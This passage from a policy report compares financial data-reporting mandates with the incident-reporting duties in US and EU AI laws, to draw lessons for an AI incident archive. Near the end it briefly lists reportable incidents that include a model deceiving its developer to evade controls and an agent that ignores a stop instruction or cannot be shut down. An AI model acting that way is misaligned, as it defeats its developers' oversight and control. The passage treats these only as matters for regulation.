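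Lewis and Schwert found the opposite for bonds, where publishing trades seemed to discourage research. A published trade reveals a conclusion that another investor has already reached, whereas readers of a company report still have to interpret it themselves. Test results and incident records from AI developers would be more like company reports, so opening them to outsiders would probably encourage research.

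Wider access also had drawbacks. Ni, Wang and Yin (2021), in *Does Modern Information Technology Attenuate Managerial Information Hoarding?*, found that companies on EDGAR faced a higher risk of sudden share price crashes. According to Goldstein, Yang and Zuo, a later requirement to file in a machine-readable format seems to have initially put small investors at a disadvantage, perhaps because large ones had better software.

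### Mortgage records and the Boston study

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 required US lenders to report where they made mortgage loans. *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (Munnell, Browne and colleagues, 1992) says that these data were never very useful for judging banks. A neighbourhood might have had few mortgages because lenders were biased or because few residents applied. In 1989 Congress required lenders to report every application, including those they rejected, along with the applicant's race, sex and income.

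The first data under the new rules covered 1990. In Boston, lenders rejected about 30% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 11% of white applicants. Lenders objected that the data left out credit histories, debts and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. Federal researchers had the same problem in 1978, when they found a racial gap in three other cities but had no credit histories to explain it.

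The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, a regional branch of the US central bank, set out to collect the missing facts. It asked 131 lenders for 38 more details on each Black and Hispanic applicant and on a random sample of white applicants, according to a later account by Browne and Tootell, two of the study's four authors. The Boston Fed was not the lenders' main regulator, so its staff could not inspect the files themselves. But the lenders knew their regulators might see the answers, which gave them a reason to be accurate.

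The extra details explained much, but not all, of the gap in rejection rates. Minority applicants were 2.7 times as likely as white applicants to be rejected in the public data, and about 1.6 times as likely after accounting for the extra details. With the same finances as white applicants, 17% of minority applicants would have been rejected, compared with 11% of white applicants. A Boston Fed summary (2020) gives a larger difference, 28% for minority applicants and 20% for white applicants, because it assumes both groups have the minority applicants' finances.

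Bank examiners had missed this pattern because they reviewed applications one at a time. Fewer than 20% of borrowers had a spotless application, so an examiner could nearly always find a respectable reason for a rejection. Lenders approved 97% of minority applicants with spotless records, but they overlooked flaws more readily for white applicants, which became visible only across hundreds of applications. This is probably the best example in finance of researchers using an archive to find a problem that inspections had missed. But the public data alone would have greatly overstated the problem.

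In 1993 the Boston Fed released its data to other researchers, after removing the lender's identity, the applicant's occupation and the census tract. Critics raised several objections to the study. The most persistent was that if lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard, the minority borrowers they approved should default less often, but the study's foreclosure figures did not suggest that they did.

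Browne and Tootell replied that this comparison works only if both groups have the same spread of risk. Suppose half of the white applicants have a 1% chance of default and half have a 5% chance, while half of the minority applicants have a 3% chance and half have a 5% chance. A lender approves every white applicant but rejects the minority applicants with a 5% chance. Approved borrowers in both groups then default at an average rate of 3%, even though the lender discriminated.

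Researchers who reanalysed the data disagreed about whether it showed discrimination. Day and Liebowitz (1998), in *Mortgage Lending to Minorities*, found that the evidence of discrimination disappeared when they removed the records with the worst irregularities. Ross and Yinger, in a book reviewing the study and its critics, concluded that the gap did represent discrimination. Bostic (1997), in *The Role of Race in Mortgage Lending*, found significant racial differences only among marginal applicants. Bostic presented this as refuting a general claim of discrimination, but it is consistent with the original finding that lenders treated spotless applicants alike.

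Regulators acted before the dispute was settled. According to the Cleveland Fed's *Measuring Pricing Bias in Mortgages* (1998), examiners at several agencies began using advanced statistical methods after the Boston study. The archive therefore changed how officials enforced an existing law, without any new rule on lending.

Some of the newer evidence is harder for outsiders to test. ABA Banking Journal's *Fed study finds ‘limited role’ for racial bias in mortgage lending* (2022) describes a Federal Reserve study that used confidential mortgage records from recent years, so a sceptic without access to those records cannot rerun the analysis. The study's result could be correct without contradicting the Boston study, since lending may have changed in three decades.

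### Bond trades with the dealers' names hidden

FINRA already sold historical TRACE data, but they did not show which dealer had made each trade. It originally held these data back for 18 months in case they revealed firms' positions or strategies, according to the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change*. Academics asked for more detail, and in February 2017 FINRA introduced a version for universities only. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-43* (2016) sets out the conditions:

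- Every trade is at least 36 months old, and a code replaces each dealer's name.
- Users must not try to identify dealers or pass the data on.
- The university must describe each study and name everyone who will see the data.
- Published results must be general enough to conceal individual dealers and trades.
- The university pays $500 a year, plus $500 to set up access.

Each university also gets its own set of dealer codes (SEC, 2016), which makes it harder for researchers to identify a dealer by pooling what they know. In return, researchers can see trades that the public never saw and the exact size of large trades.

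The codes let economists follow a dealer from one trade to the next. Without them, a researcher might see a bond sell for $98 and later for $99, but could not tell whether the same dealer had bought it and resold it at a profit. Using such codes, Asquith and colleagues found that a round trip cost an average of $2,562 when a dealer bought from one customer and sold to another, and $1,035 when only dealers took part.

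Researchers still cannot answer some questions when dealers' names are hidden. Bessembinder, Jacobsen and colleagues (2018), in *Capital Commitment and Illiquidity in Corporate Bonds*, found that average trading costs did not rise notably between 2006 and 2016. They also found a change that this average alone would miss: dealers owned by banks were committing less capital, while other dealers were committing more. Researchers could not have seen this from coded data, because a code does not show whether a bank owns the dealer. Bessembinder and colleagues had data with dealer identifiers by March 2016, almost a year before FINRA's university version existed, so they must have obtained it some other way. Special arrangements like this can let researchers answer more questions, but others may be unable to repeat the work.

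Bond researchers have learned why it matters to repeat an analysis. In 2019 three professors published a model of what drives corporate bond returns, and other papers cited it more than 400 times. Alexander Dickerson, then a doctoral student, could not reproduce the results and assumed he was making a mistake, according to one of his co-authors, writing for Warwick Business School. In *Priced risk in corporate bonds*, Dickerson, Mueller and Robotti (2023) found that in two of the model's factors, the next month's return was entered as the current month's for more than ten years of the data. With the errors corrected, the model performed no better than a much simpler one, and the journal retracted the original paper.

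The problem went beyond one paper. In *The Corporate Bond Factor Replication Crisis*, Dickerson, Robotti and Rossetti (2026) tested 108 signals that supposedly help explain bond returns, and most of the previously documented ones failed after correction. They published a cleaned version of the TRACE data so that others could start from the same records. Access to TRACE had let researchers produce many false findings, but it also let a student with no special connections expose them. If the same mistake had occurred inside a regulator, very few people could have found it.

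Bond dealers worried more about being identified than about how recent the data were. The BDA, one of their trade associations, supported a plan to cut the delay on the ordinary historical data from 18 months to six, but it opposed the university version because it included an identifier for each dealer.

### Derivatives data reserved for officials

Economists who want to study the EU's derivatives reports generally have to work for an authority that receives them. In the European Central Bank working paper *Evaluating market risk from leveraged derivative exposures*, Jukonis (2022) used the reports to model failures like that of Archegos. In the model, the banks' forced sales also hurt other banks and clients with similar positions. Some banks lost far more than others because their positions were concentrated and they had many links to the rest of the market.

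Supervisors could use such a model to challenge banks' estimates of their losses in a crisis. But Jukonis reported that authorities were not yet using the derivatives data in bank stress tests, more than eight years after reporting began. The data were hard to handle, and the market was hard to model. Academics with time and the right skills might have helped if they could have seen the records.

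Outsiders also cannot check the results. Jukonis shows part of a chart of individual banks' positions but omits the amounts for confidentiality. EMIR's professional secrecy rule generally lets officials publish confidential information only as summaries or totals that do not identify a firm. A widely discussed firm is the hardest to keep anonymous, because any figure about it identifies it. That probably explains why ESMA's main findings on Archegos were proportions, which nobody outside the authorities can recalculate.

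Staff researchers also risk embarrassing their employer with their results. The European Central Bank publishes working papers with a disclaimer that the views are the author's own. The disclaimer gives staff some freedom, but it does not help critics test their work.

### The US Office of Financial Research

In 2010 Congress created the Office of Financial Research, part of the Treasury, to collect and study financial data. Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?* describes the office's work on repo, the secured borrowing that later caused most of the trouble for UK pension funds. The office began collecting data on centrally cleared repo in 2019 and, in 2022, on repo deals made directly between two parties.

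According to the Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*, a new data collection let regulators see more than $5 trillion of repo in addition to the roughly $7 trillion they could already see. The office shares detailed records with regulators in confidence and publishes totals. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York uses some of the office's data to calculate SOFR, the interest rate benchmark that replaced the discredited LIBOR.

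The Treasury has since shrunk the office, which has lost most of its staff. Its opponents in Congress called its work redundant and objected to its power to charge fees, but their bills to abolish it failed.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 (estimate) | Fiscal 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 189 | 72 | 72 |
| Research and analysis staff | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| Spending | $100.5 million | $85.5 million | $62.0 million |

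It also closed a shared computing platform where other agencies were supposed to analyse data together. Government Executive (2026) reported that the layoffs would take effect by mid-May and would not reduce the deficit, because fees on large financial institutions pay for the office.

An industry levy therefore did not protect the office's research. If only one office can study an archive, a government can end the research without repealing the reporting duty, and companies will keep filing reports that hardly anyone reads. Research at universities with their own access would be harder to end, though it would still depend on the authority for new data.

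### The case for keeping an archive closed

The table compares the four main archives.

| Archive | Who can use it | Typical delay | What stays hidden | Who can check a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDGAR | Anyone | None | Nothing in a public filing | Anyone |
| Boston Fed mortgage data | Researchers | About three years | Lender, census tract and occupation | Other researchers |
| Academic TRACE | Universities | Three years | Dealers' names | Other universities that subscribe |
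| EU derivatives reports | Listed authorities and their staff | About a day | Almost everything except totals | Staff at authorities with the same data |

Companies' strongest objection to openness is that competitors could learn their secrets. Delaying release helps if the secrets lose their value with time. A dealer's position is usually worthless to rivals after three years, and many AI training methods may become outdated as quickly. Hiding names would work much less well for AI companies than for bond dealers, who are numerous enough for a code to conceal one of them. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a model's release date or training compute could identify the company. An AI authority would therefore probably have to approve each research project and keep the records on its own computers.

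Some information poses a security risk that delay does not remove. For example, a report detailing exactly how a model had helped a tester design a pathogen would still be unsafe to share after three years. An archive of every developer's secrets would also attract thieves, and each additional user would increase the risk of theft. The EU's closed system suits such records, even though few people could check the officials' conclusions.

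Openness may also make reports less candid. A company that expects critics to read its account of an incident will probably have lawyers write it, with the caution that Casper and colleagues describe. Goldstein, Yang and Zuo acknowledge that EDGAR may have changed what companies wrote as well as who read it. The mortgage data were less exposed to this problem because lenders reported fixed facts, such as an applicant's income and whether they approved the loan, and did not have to explain themselves. An AI authority could open the factual fields to outsiders first and the written accounts later, one type of incident at a time, and check whether the accounts then became shorter or vaguer.

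## How long the financial mandates took, and when rules followed

In the earlier worked example, good reports justified waiting at most 4.2 years for a binding rule. Of the five large financial reporting mandates compared here, only TRACE led to a rule within that time, counting from the decision to require reports.

This report has not yet discussed two of the five mandates. One covers security-based swaps, which are swaps on the shares or debt of one company or a small group of companies. Archegos used swaps of this kind. The SEC, not the CFTC, oversees them. The other mandate is the Consolidated Audit Trail, a record of every order for US shares and share options, which the SEC required after the "flash crash" of May 2010.

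| Mandate | Decision | First reports | Usable for some purpose by | Clear example of a rule based on the data | Later overhaul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | January 2001 | July 2002 | November 2002 | January 2003: prices published for more bonds | Extended to US government bonds, July 2017 |
| US swaps | July 2010 | December 2012 | March 2014 | November 2018: size at which a firm must register as a swap dealer | Rewritten in 2020, in force December 2022 |
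| US security-based swaps | July 2010 | November 2021 | June 2023 | None | Adopted the CFTC's format before launch |
| EMIR | July 2012 | February 2014 | 2018 | About 2025: publication delays and clearing thresholds | New format, April 2024 |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | July 2012 | 2020 | September 2021 | March 2024: disclosure of how well brokers and trading venues fill orders | SEC takeover proposed, November 2026 |

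The dates for usable data are rough, because records can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. The March 2014 date for US swaps shows only that CFTC economists could produce a weekly summary by then. The September 2021 date for the Audit Trail is when FINRA retired its own older order records after deciding that the new data were accurate and reliable enough, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Regulators may also have used some of the data for rules earlier and less visibly, so the rule dates are best read as the latest dates by which that use began.

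### Fast launches and slow ones

The EU adopted EMIR and the SEC ordered the Audit Trail within two weeks of each other in July 2012. European firms were filing derivatives reports 19 months later, but in the United States the exchanges took until November 2016 to get a plan for the Audit Trail approved, and brokers did not start reporting until 2020.

The EU had a head start of about six years when it launched reporting, but it then lost all of that lead and slightly more. From decision to a clear example of a rule, the Audit Trail took nearly 12 years and EMIR about 13. FINRA could rely on Audit Trail data about a year after brokers began reporting, whereas EU repositories still could not pair 40% of derivatives reports after almost eight years. The comparison somewhat favors the Audit Trail, because an order for shares has fewer terms than a derivative.

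TRACE had nearly everything in its favour. A bond trade takes only a few fields to describe. One organisation, the NASD, ran the system, set the format before launch and could discipline the dealers who had to use it. The main dispute was over how much to publish, which the NASD could settle in stages while the reports were coming in.

US swap reporting started almost as fast as reporting under EMIR, but the products were complicated, several repositories competed, and there was no common format. Officials then spent most of a decade fixing the resulting problems.

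Security-based swaps show that product complexity explains only part of the delay. Congress ordered reporting for them in the same 2010 law that covered other swaps, yet their reporting began almost nine years later than reporting for other swaps. The SEC did not finish its reporting rule until 2015, and it tied the start date to the registration of dealers under separate rules, which took until 2021. Archegos defaulted in March of that year, about seven months before reporting began, so the reports did not cover its US swaps. The late start did let firms reuse the format they already had for the CFTC. SEC staff used the reports in 2023 to test thresholds for a proposed rule on large positions, but the SEC withdrew the proposal in 2025.

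An AI law could avoid that problem by setting a due date for the first report that applies whether or not the agency has finished its other rules.

Five cases are too few to separate these causes, because the mandates with many operators also tended to have complex products. The table also covers only mandates that lasted long enough to produce reports, not those that governments abandoned before launch, so the typical timetable is probably worse than this one. But computing has improved a great deal. The CFTC's programs crashed in 2013 on a few thousand swaps a day, a volume that systems now handle easily, and current AI models could do much of the work of cleaning and comparing records. These improvements would have shortened the repairs to swap data, but done little to shorten the years that regulators and firms spent arguing over definitions, formats and payment.

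### The flash crash and the Audit Trail

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The SEC and the CFTC took almost five months to publish a full explanation. The records were scattered among exchanges, brokers and several older databases, and the SEC describes combining them as slow, complex and prone to error.

The oldest of these sources began as paper questionnaires that officials sent to brokers, known as "blue sheets" for their colour. The electronic version, still in use, covers only completed trades. This is a serious gap because some forms of manipulation depend on orders that never become trades. In "spoofing", for example, a trader places large orders to create a false impression of demand, then cancels them before anyone can accept them.

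The Audit Trail records every step of an order. Suppose an investor orders 1,000 shares through a broker. The broker passes the order to a second broker, which sends it to an exchange. The exchange fills 600 and the investor cancels the rest. Each firm reports its own part under its own order number, and the system links the numbers so an official can follow the order from the investor's request to the cancellation.

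In 2016 the SEC expected the consolidated audit trail to cost about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges' original budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, over four times as much. After a round of cuts, the 2026 budget is about $156 million, still nearly three times the forecast. Building the system had already cost more than $500 million, according to Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail*.

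Most of the overrun probably came from volume. The 2016 plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024, about ten times as many. Quotes for options alone rose almost 28-fold between early 2017 and early 2025. The cost per record was lower than planned. The original forecast works out at about $3.80 per million records, while the 2025 budget divided by the 2024 volume comes to about $1.60.

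An AI archive that collected a few hundred reports a year would not have this problem, but the problem could be severe for one that collected logs of what AI agents do, because the volume of those logs may grow as unpredictably as the volume of options quotes did.

The SEC also had to undo part of the design. The original plan called for collecting investors' social security numbers, dates of birth, names and addresses. The SEC exempted the exchanges from collecting some of these in 2020 and more in 2025, and in January 2026 it let them delete what they already held. The American Securities Association, a trade group that led the opposition, called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Officials who need a customer's name now have to ask the broker for it, often through the blue-sheet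 system.

### Who should pay

A single company, CAT LLC, runs the Audit Trail, but the exchanges and FINRA own it jointly and each has one vote. FINRA complained that four groups of affiliated exchanges held 21 of the 27 votes. Brokers had no vote at all, although they paid much of the bill. The exchanges could therefore approve spending that fell largely on others, and the courts and the SEC have spent the past 17 months on the consequences:

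- **July 2025.** A federal appeals court unanimously struck down the SEC's 2023 funding plan. It found that the SEC had no sufficient basis for letting exchanges pass the cost on to brokers, according to WatersTechnology's *CAT funding plan struck down by US appeals court*. The court put its decision on hold so that the SEC could do an economic analysis.
- **September 2025.** The SEC relaxed some of the system's requirements to save money. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said the Audit Trail had to become more efficient, "especially after the recent decision", as Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reports.
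- **December 2025.** With no approved funding, the operator budgeted for a year without income. CAT LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) shows reserves of $119 million running out by the end of September.
- **February 2026.** The SEC refused to act immediately to stop the operator spending fees it had collected under the rejected plan, according to Corso (2026), in *SEC Rejects Call To Halt Consolidated Audit Trail Spending*.
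- **March 2026.** The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026) approved a new plan. Exchanges and FINRA pay a third of the cost, buyers' brokers a third and sellers' brokers a third. The operator may not bill brokers after March 2028. The American Securities Association was back in court eight days after the order.
- **May 2026.** FINRA filed a new fee on brokers to cover costs from May to December, as the Federal Register (2026) records.

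On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Audit Trail. Exchanges and brokers would report much the same data directly to the SEC or a body it chose, and Congress would fund the system. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), the change would end the role of 29 exchanges and associations in running it, and the public can comment until 25 January 2027. Randall reports savings of more than $100 million a year, but the budget had already fallen by about $92 million between 2025 and 2026, so earlier cuts may account for much of that figure.

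Many of the firms that paid for the old system, including Citadel, Nasdaq and FINRA, support public funding. It would improve on that system by putting one body in charge of the design and the budget, but it would also make the archive depend on annual decisions in Congress. A levy on financial institutions paid for the Office of Financial Research, which still lost most of its staff, so industry funding doesn't guarantee an archive's future either.

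For AI, the safest course is probably for the original law to specify who pays for the archive. A handful of frontier developers could easily fund a small one, but any of them could also afford to challenge the charge in court.

### The cost of reporting the same trade twice

European regulators avoided a long fight over funding, but their reporting rules came to overlap. A bank that trades a derivative may have to report it under EMIR and again under MiFIR, a law aimed partly at detecting market abuse. The two regimes use different forms, checks and channels, and SFTR adds a third set for securities loans.

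ESMA's *Final Report On the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (July 2026) traced most of the reporting burden to three causes: legislators keep changing the regimes on separate timetables, firms report the same trades more than once, and the two parties to a trade have to reconcile their versions of it. For the largest reporting firms, adapting to new requirements costs about as much as the reporting itself.

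ESMA recommends a single framework in which firms "report once" and authorities take what they need from that report. Deloitte surveyed firms about the likely costs, and ESMA scaled up their answers to the whole market in three ways. The amounts below are in billions of euros.

| | Weighted by the actual mix of firms | Weighted by the survey's assumed mix | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current cost per year | 1.62 | 1.04 | 4.18 |
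| One-off cost of changing | 1.54 | 0.91 | 3.65 |
| Cost per year afterwards | 1.27 | 0.79 | 3.17 |
| Annual saving | 22% | 24% | 24% |
| Net benefit over ten years | 1.45 | 1.25 | 4.98 |

Under all three methods, firms would recover the cost of the change after three or four years. ESMA takes some confidence from this agreement, but all three methods start from the same small survey, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. For the surveyed firms alone, the net benefit was only about €9 million over ten years. The fourfold spread in current costs better reflects how uncertain these figures are. A European Commission study of compliance costs found a similarly wide range, from €0.8 billion to €3.5 billion a year, for a somewhat different set of duties.

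The gains would also be uneven. Investment firms would recover their costs within a year. Companies outside finance would recover only about 30% of theirs in ten years, though ESMA doubts that figure because some of them could not separate out their EU reporting costs. Repositories and other market infrastructure firms might pay more.

The estimates leave out the possible loss of a check on the data. ESMA considers two-sided reporting poor value where the second report largely repeats the first, and one of its interim options would have one party report for both and end reconciliation. But the second report allowed repositories to discover that millions of derivatives had no match. If the EU removes it without adding another check, the data may appear cleaner because mismatches are no longer being detected.

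Public authorities spend far less than firms on the three regimes. Those that answered ESMA's questions spend about €19 million a year in total, less than 2% of the lowest estimate of firms' costs. They expect a single framework to cut their running costs by 9–11%, after a large initial outlay. Given how long officials took to use EMIR data, the EU has probably required too much reporting and paid for too little analysis. An AI authority with a short form and a well-funded staff would require less reporting and pay for more analysis.

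A single framework is still years away. EU legislators would have to amend all three laws, and ESMA has not decided whether to use national systems, a central hub or a mixture. National authorities insist on keeping unrestricted access to the raw data.

### The rules that came from the data

Despite these delays, the reports eventually shaped rules. EMIR is the clearest case because its data had been so poor. Even so, ESMA used the data to draft two sets of requirements more than ten years after reporting began.

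The first governs which derivatives trades the public sees straight away and which large trades dealers may publish late. To choose sensible cut-offs, ESMA needed to know how often each type of contract trades and in what sizes, and the reports record both.

The other concerns clearing, in which a central institution stands between the two parties and guarantees payment to both. EMIR requires firms to clear certain derivatives once their positions pass a threshold. The EU changed how firms calculate those positions in 2024, so the old thresholds no longer suited the calculation. ESMA could use the reports to estimate which firms would fall above or below a new threshold before proposing it.

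The CFTC similarly used swap data to decide how much business a firm could do before it had to register as a dealer. The threshold was due to drop from $8 billion of swaps a year to $3 billion. In November 2018, after studying the reports, the CFTC kept it at $8 billion. An archive can therefore support a decision to regulate less than planned, which developers may find reassuring.

In each case, legislators had already decided on the duty, and officials used the data to set a number within it. The G20 had called for central clearing in 2009, before EMIR reports existed. TRACE's data led only to wider publication of the same data. No government in these examples started with reports alone and then decided from them that an industry needed a new kind of safety rule.

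The Audit Trail comes closer to being a case where reporting led to rules. In December 2022 the SEC made four proposals to change how US shares trade. According to *Government in the Dark*, an article by SIFMA, a trade association for brokers, banks and asset managers, each proposal relied extensively on Audit Trail data to identify problems and justify the remedy. The SEC adopted one in March 2024, which expanded what brokers and trading venues must disclose about how well they fill customers' orders. In September 2024 it adopted another, a binding rule on how the market operates, which changed the price steps in which some shares trade and lowered the fees exchanges may charge. The SEC withdrew the other two in June 2025, under a new chairman.

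The proposals came about two and a half years after brokers began reporting, and the first final rule came less than four years after reporting began. The Audit Trail meets the 4.2-year limit if the time is counted from the first report. Governments that want to match this timing would need to avoid the eight years of preparation that preceded reporting.

SIFMA objects that nobody outside the government could check the analysis. In February 2023, it requested anonymised data under the Freedom of Information Act. The SEC put the request in a queue where processing would not begin for at least three years, and declined to release anonymised extracts with the rule. SIFMA argues, citing several court decisions, that US administrative law requires an agency to show the public the data behind a proposed rule.

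SIFMA's objection is sound, even though its members had money at stake and the group has criticised the Audit Trail on many other grounds. Dickerson and colleagues found the errors in bond research only because they could obtain the same data, and an error in the SEC's analysis could easily have gone unnoticed.

A US agency that based an AI rule on confidential reports would face the same challenge, probably from the developers that had asked for confidentiality. As a remedy, SIFMA suggests a secure system in which outsiders can examine the data without removing them. Such a system would suit an AI archive and would be much easier to set up before the first rule than during a lawsuit.

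### The US cyber incident law

Reporting has also started late outside finance. In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) after attacks on the software supplier SolarWinds and the Colonial Pipeline. CIRCIA is more like an AI incident law than any of the financial mandates are, because companies would report rare and awkward events instead of routine trades.

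The law requires organisations that run essential services, such as power and water, to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. This duty does not take effect until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has a rule in force. Congress left much of the detail to CISA, including exactly which organisations and incidents the duty covers.

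CISA published a draft rule in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (July 2026) attributed the delays partly to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security. CISA missed the September target as well. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October and that the review was still pending on 10 November. More than four and a half years after the law passed, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. CISA introduced a more detailed reporting form in November, but companies don't have to use it.

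Many commenters on the draft wanted a narrower scope, a lighter burden and a closer fit with other federal reporting rules. In Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross says "a lot of attention" has gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements.

The EU, by contrast, started collecting derivatives reports quickly and now faces a bill of at least €0.9 billion to merge the overlapping regimes. The United States is trying to remove the overlaps in advance, and has no compulsory company reports under CIRCIA to learn from. For AI, starting early is probably the better risk, because merging the forms of a few developers would cost far less than reorganising the reports of 184,000 firms.

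## What AI laws now require developers to report

California and the European Union already require AI developers to report serious incidents, although CISA's cyber incident rule is still unfinished. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, and a bill is before Congress. The first US reporting requirement for AI developers, in an order by President Biden, covered different information and lasted less than 15 months.

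### The 2023 executive order

Biden's order of 30 October 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or intended to. These are general-purpose models powerful enough to pose a serious security risk. Until Commerce chose its own threshold, the duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. Companies had to report:

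- their current and planned training, and how they secured it
- who owned and held each model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model cause harm, on subjects such as biological weapons, hacking and self-replication

Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. When a developer rented chips from one of these owners, officials could have checked the developer's figures against the owner's, as EU regulators can when both parties report a swap.

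Commerce met its deadline. Its Bureau of Industry and Security issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, 88 days after the order, according to the bureau's draft rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). TRACE had taken 18 months to go from decision to first report. Commerce could move quickly because the Defense Production Act of 1950 already let it demand information from industry, and because it had few companies to ask. Major developers and computing providers had sent initial responses by September 2024, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*.

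The draft rule would have replaced the one-off survey with quarterly reports. A company would have had to notify the bureau of any training run above the threshold that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months, then answer detailed questions within 30 days. A company that stopped training such models would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters, so that officials could tell whether it had nothing to report or had stopped reporting. The bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. For 15 companies, that is roughly two months of one employee's time at each.

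The bureau also avoided part of the CFTC's early mistake with swap data by telling developers how to count operations and defining training to include reinforcement learning. But it did not say whether to add up the operations from the different stages of a model's training.

The order did not require incident reports. Its purpose was also narrower than that of a reporting-first regime. The bureau wanted to know whether military suppliers could rely on these models and whether the government should stimulate their development, and it did not present the reports as a basis for general safety rules.

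CIO Dive reports that President Trump rescinded the requirement on his first day in office in 2025, calling it overly burdensome. The rule was still a draft in November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, and Commerce apparently never finalised it. It is unclear what happened to the survey responses. The Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing them unless the president decides that withholding them harms national defence, so researchers could not have used them anyway. Commerce collected reports faster than any of the financial regulators had, but a new president can end an archive that depends on an executive order.

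### The reporting duties compared

Later laws focus on critical safety incidents, a legal category covering a few kinds of serious event. The table compares these laws with the 2023 order. The duties in the FRONTIER Act, the federal bill, are only proposed.

| | Who reports | Trigger | Main contents | Deadline | Who may see it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order (revoked) | Developers and owners of large clusters | A current or planned run above 10^26 operations | Training plans, security, red-team results | Quarterly, under the draft rule | Federal officials | Set by the Defense Production Act |
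| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Critical safety incident | Date, reason it qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | State officials, who may share it with other parts of government | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York, from 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | The same four items as in California | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
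| Illinois, from 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | Modelled on California's law | 72 hours | State officials | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of models above 10^25 operations deployed in the EU | Serious incident | Root cause, chain of events, corrective measures | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | European AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
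| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Critical safety incident | California's four items, plus any that officials add | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Commerce officials, and state attorneys general who opt in | $1 million per violation per day |

The 24-hour reports go to the police or another suitable authority because their purpose is to get help quickly. The longer deadlines matter more for an archive, but the difference between three days and fifteen is less important than it looks, since a developer that knows what happened can describe it in either time. The laws differ far more in which events they cover and how much information they require about each one.

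### Which incidents count

In their guide for laboratory staff, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, Kodama and Chen (2026) explain that California requires developers to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if it leads to death or injury. In the EU, the theft would be a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody were hurt, and developers that follow the Code of Practice would have five days to report it. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have 72 hours.

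California also requires a report of loss of control only if it causes death or injury, whereas the federal bill would cover any loss of control. The main near miss that California covers is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but the law excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. California officials would therefore often learn of a danger only after someone had been harmed.

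The size threshold excludes more events. California requires incident reports only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a level most of the Claude models released in 2026 did not reach. The statute encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require it. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and should cover many of these models. California does have a way to correct the problem. Its Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and may recommend changes, according to the National Law Review. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, even though training is becoming more efficient.

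Developers will also have to interpret undefined terms. The FRONTIER Act lists "loss of control" as an incident without defining it, so one company might report an agent that ignored a single instruction to stop, while another might report only an agent it could not shut down at all. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a comment on a separate proposal, warns that the phrase "critical safety incident" could cause the same problem as the 2022 cyber law, which after four years still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. The authority could reduce the problem by publishing worked examples of what to report.

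California's 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, so a company could argue that it has discovered nothing until its investigation ends. The FRONTIER Act's deadline would run from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which leaves less room for delay.

### What officials learn from a report

California's statute, as published by Counsel Stack, requires an incident report to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It does not expressly require the model's name, its training compute, its earlier test results or the cause of the incident. A developer that learns more may amend its report but does not have to.

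A short form suits the first few days, when a company may know little. But if nobody follows up, officials will be able to count incidents but won't learn much about why they happened. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers must also send an update at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved. Within 60 days of resolving it, they must file a final report with a root cause analysis and the measures they took or recommend. This design is better for an archive because it allows a quick first report and still requires a thorough final one.

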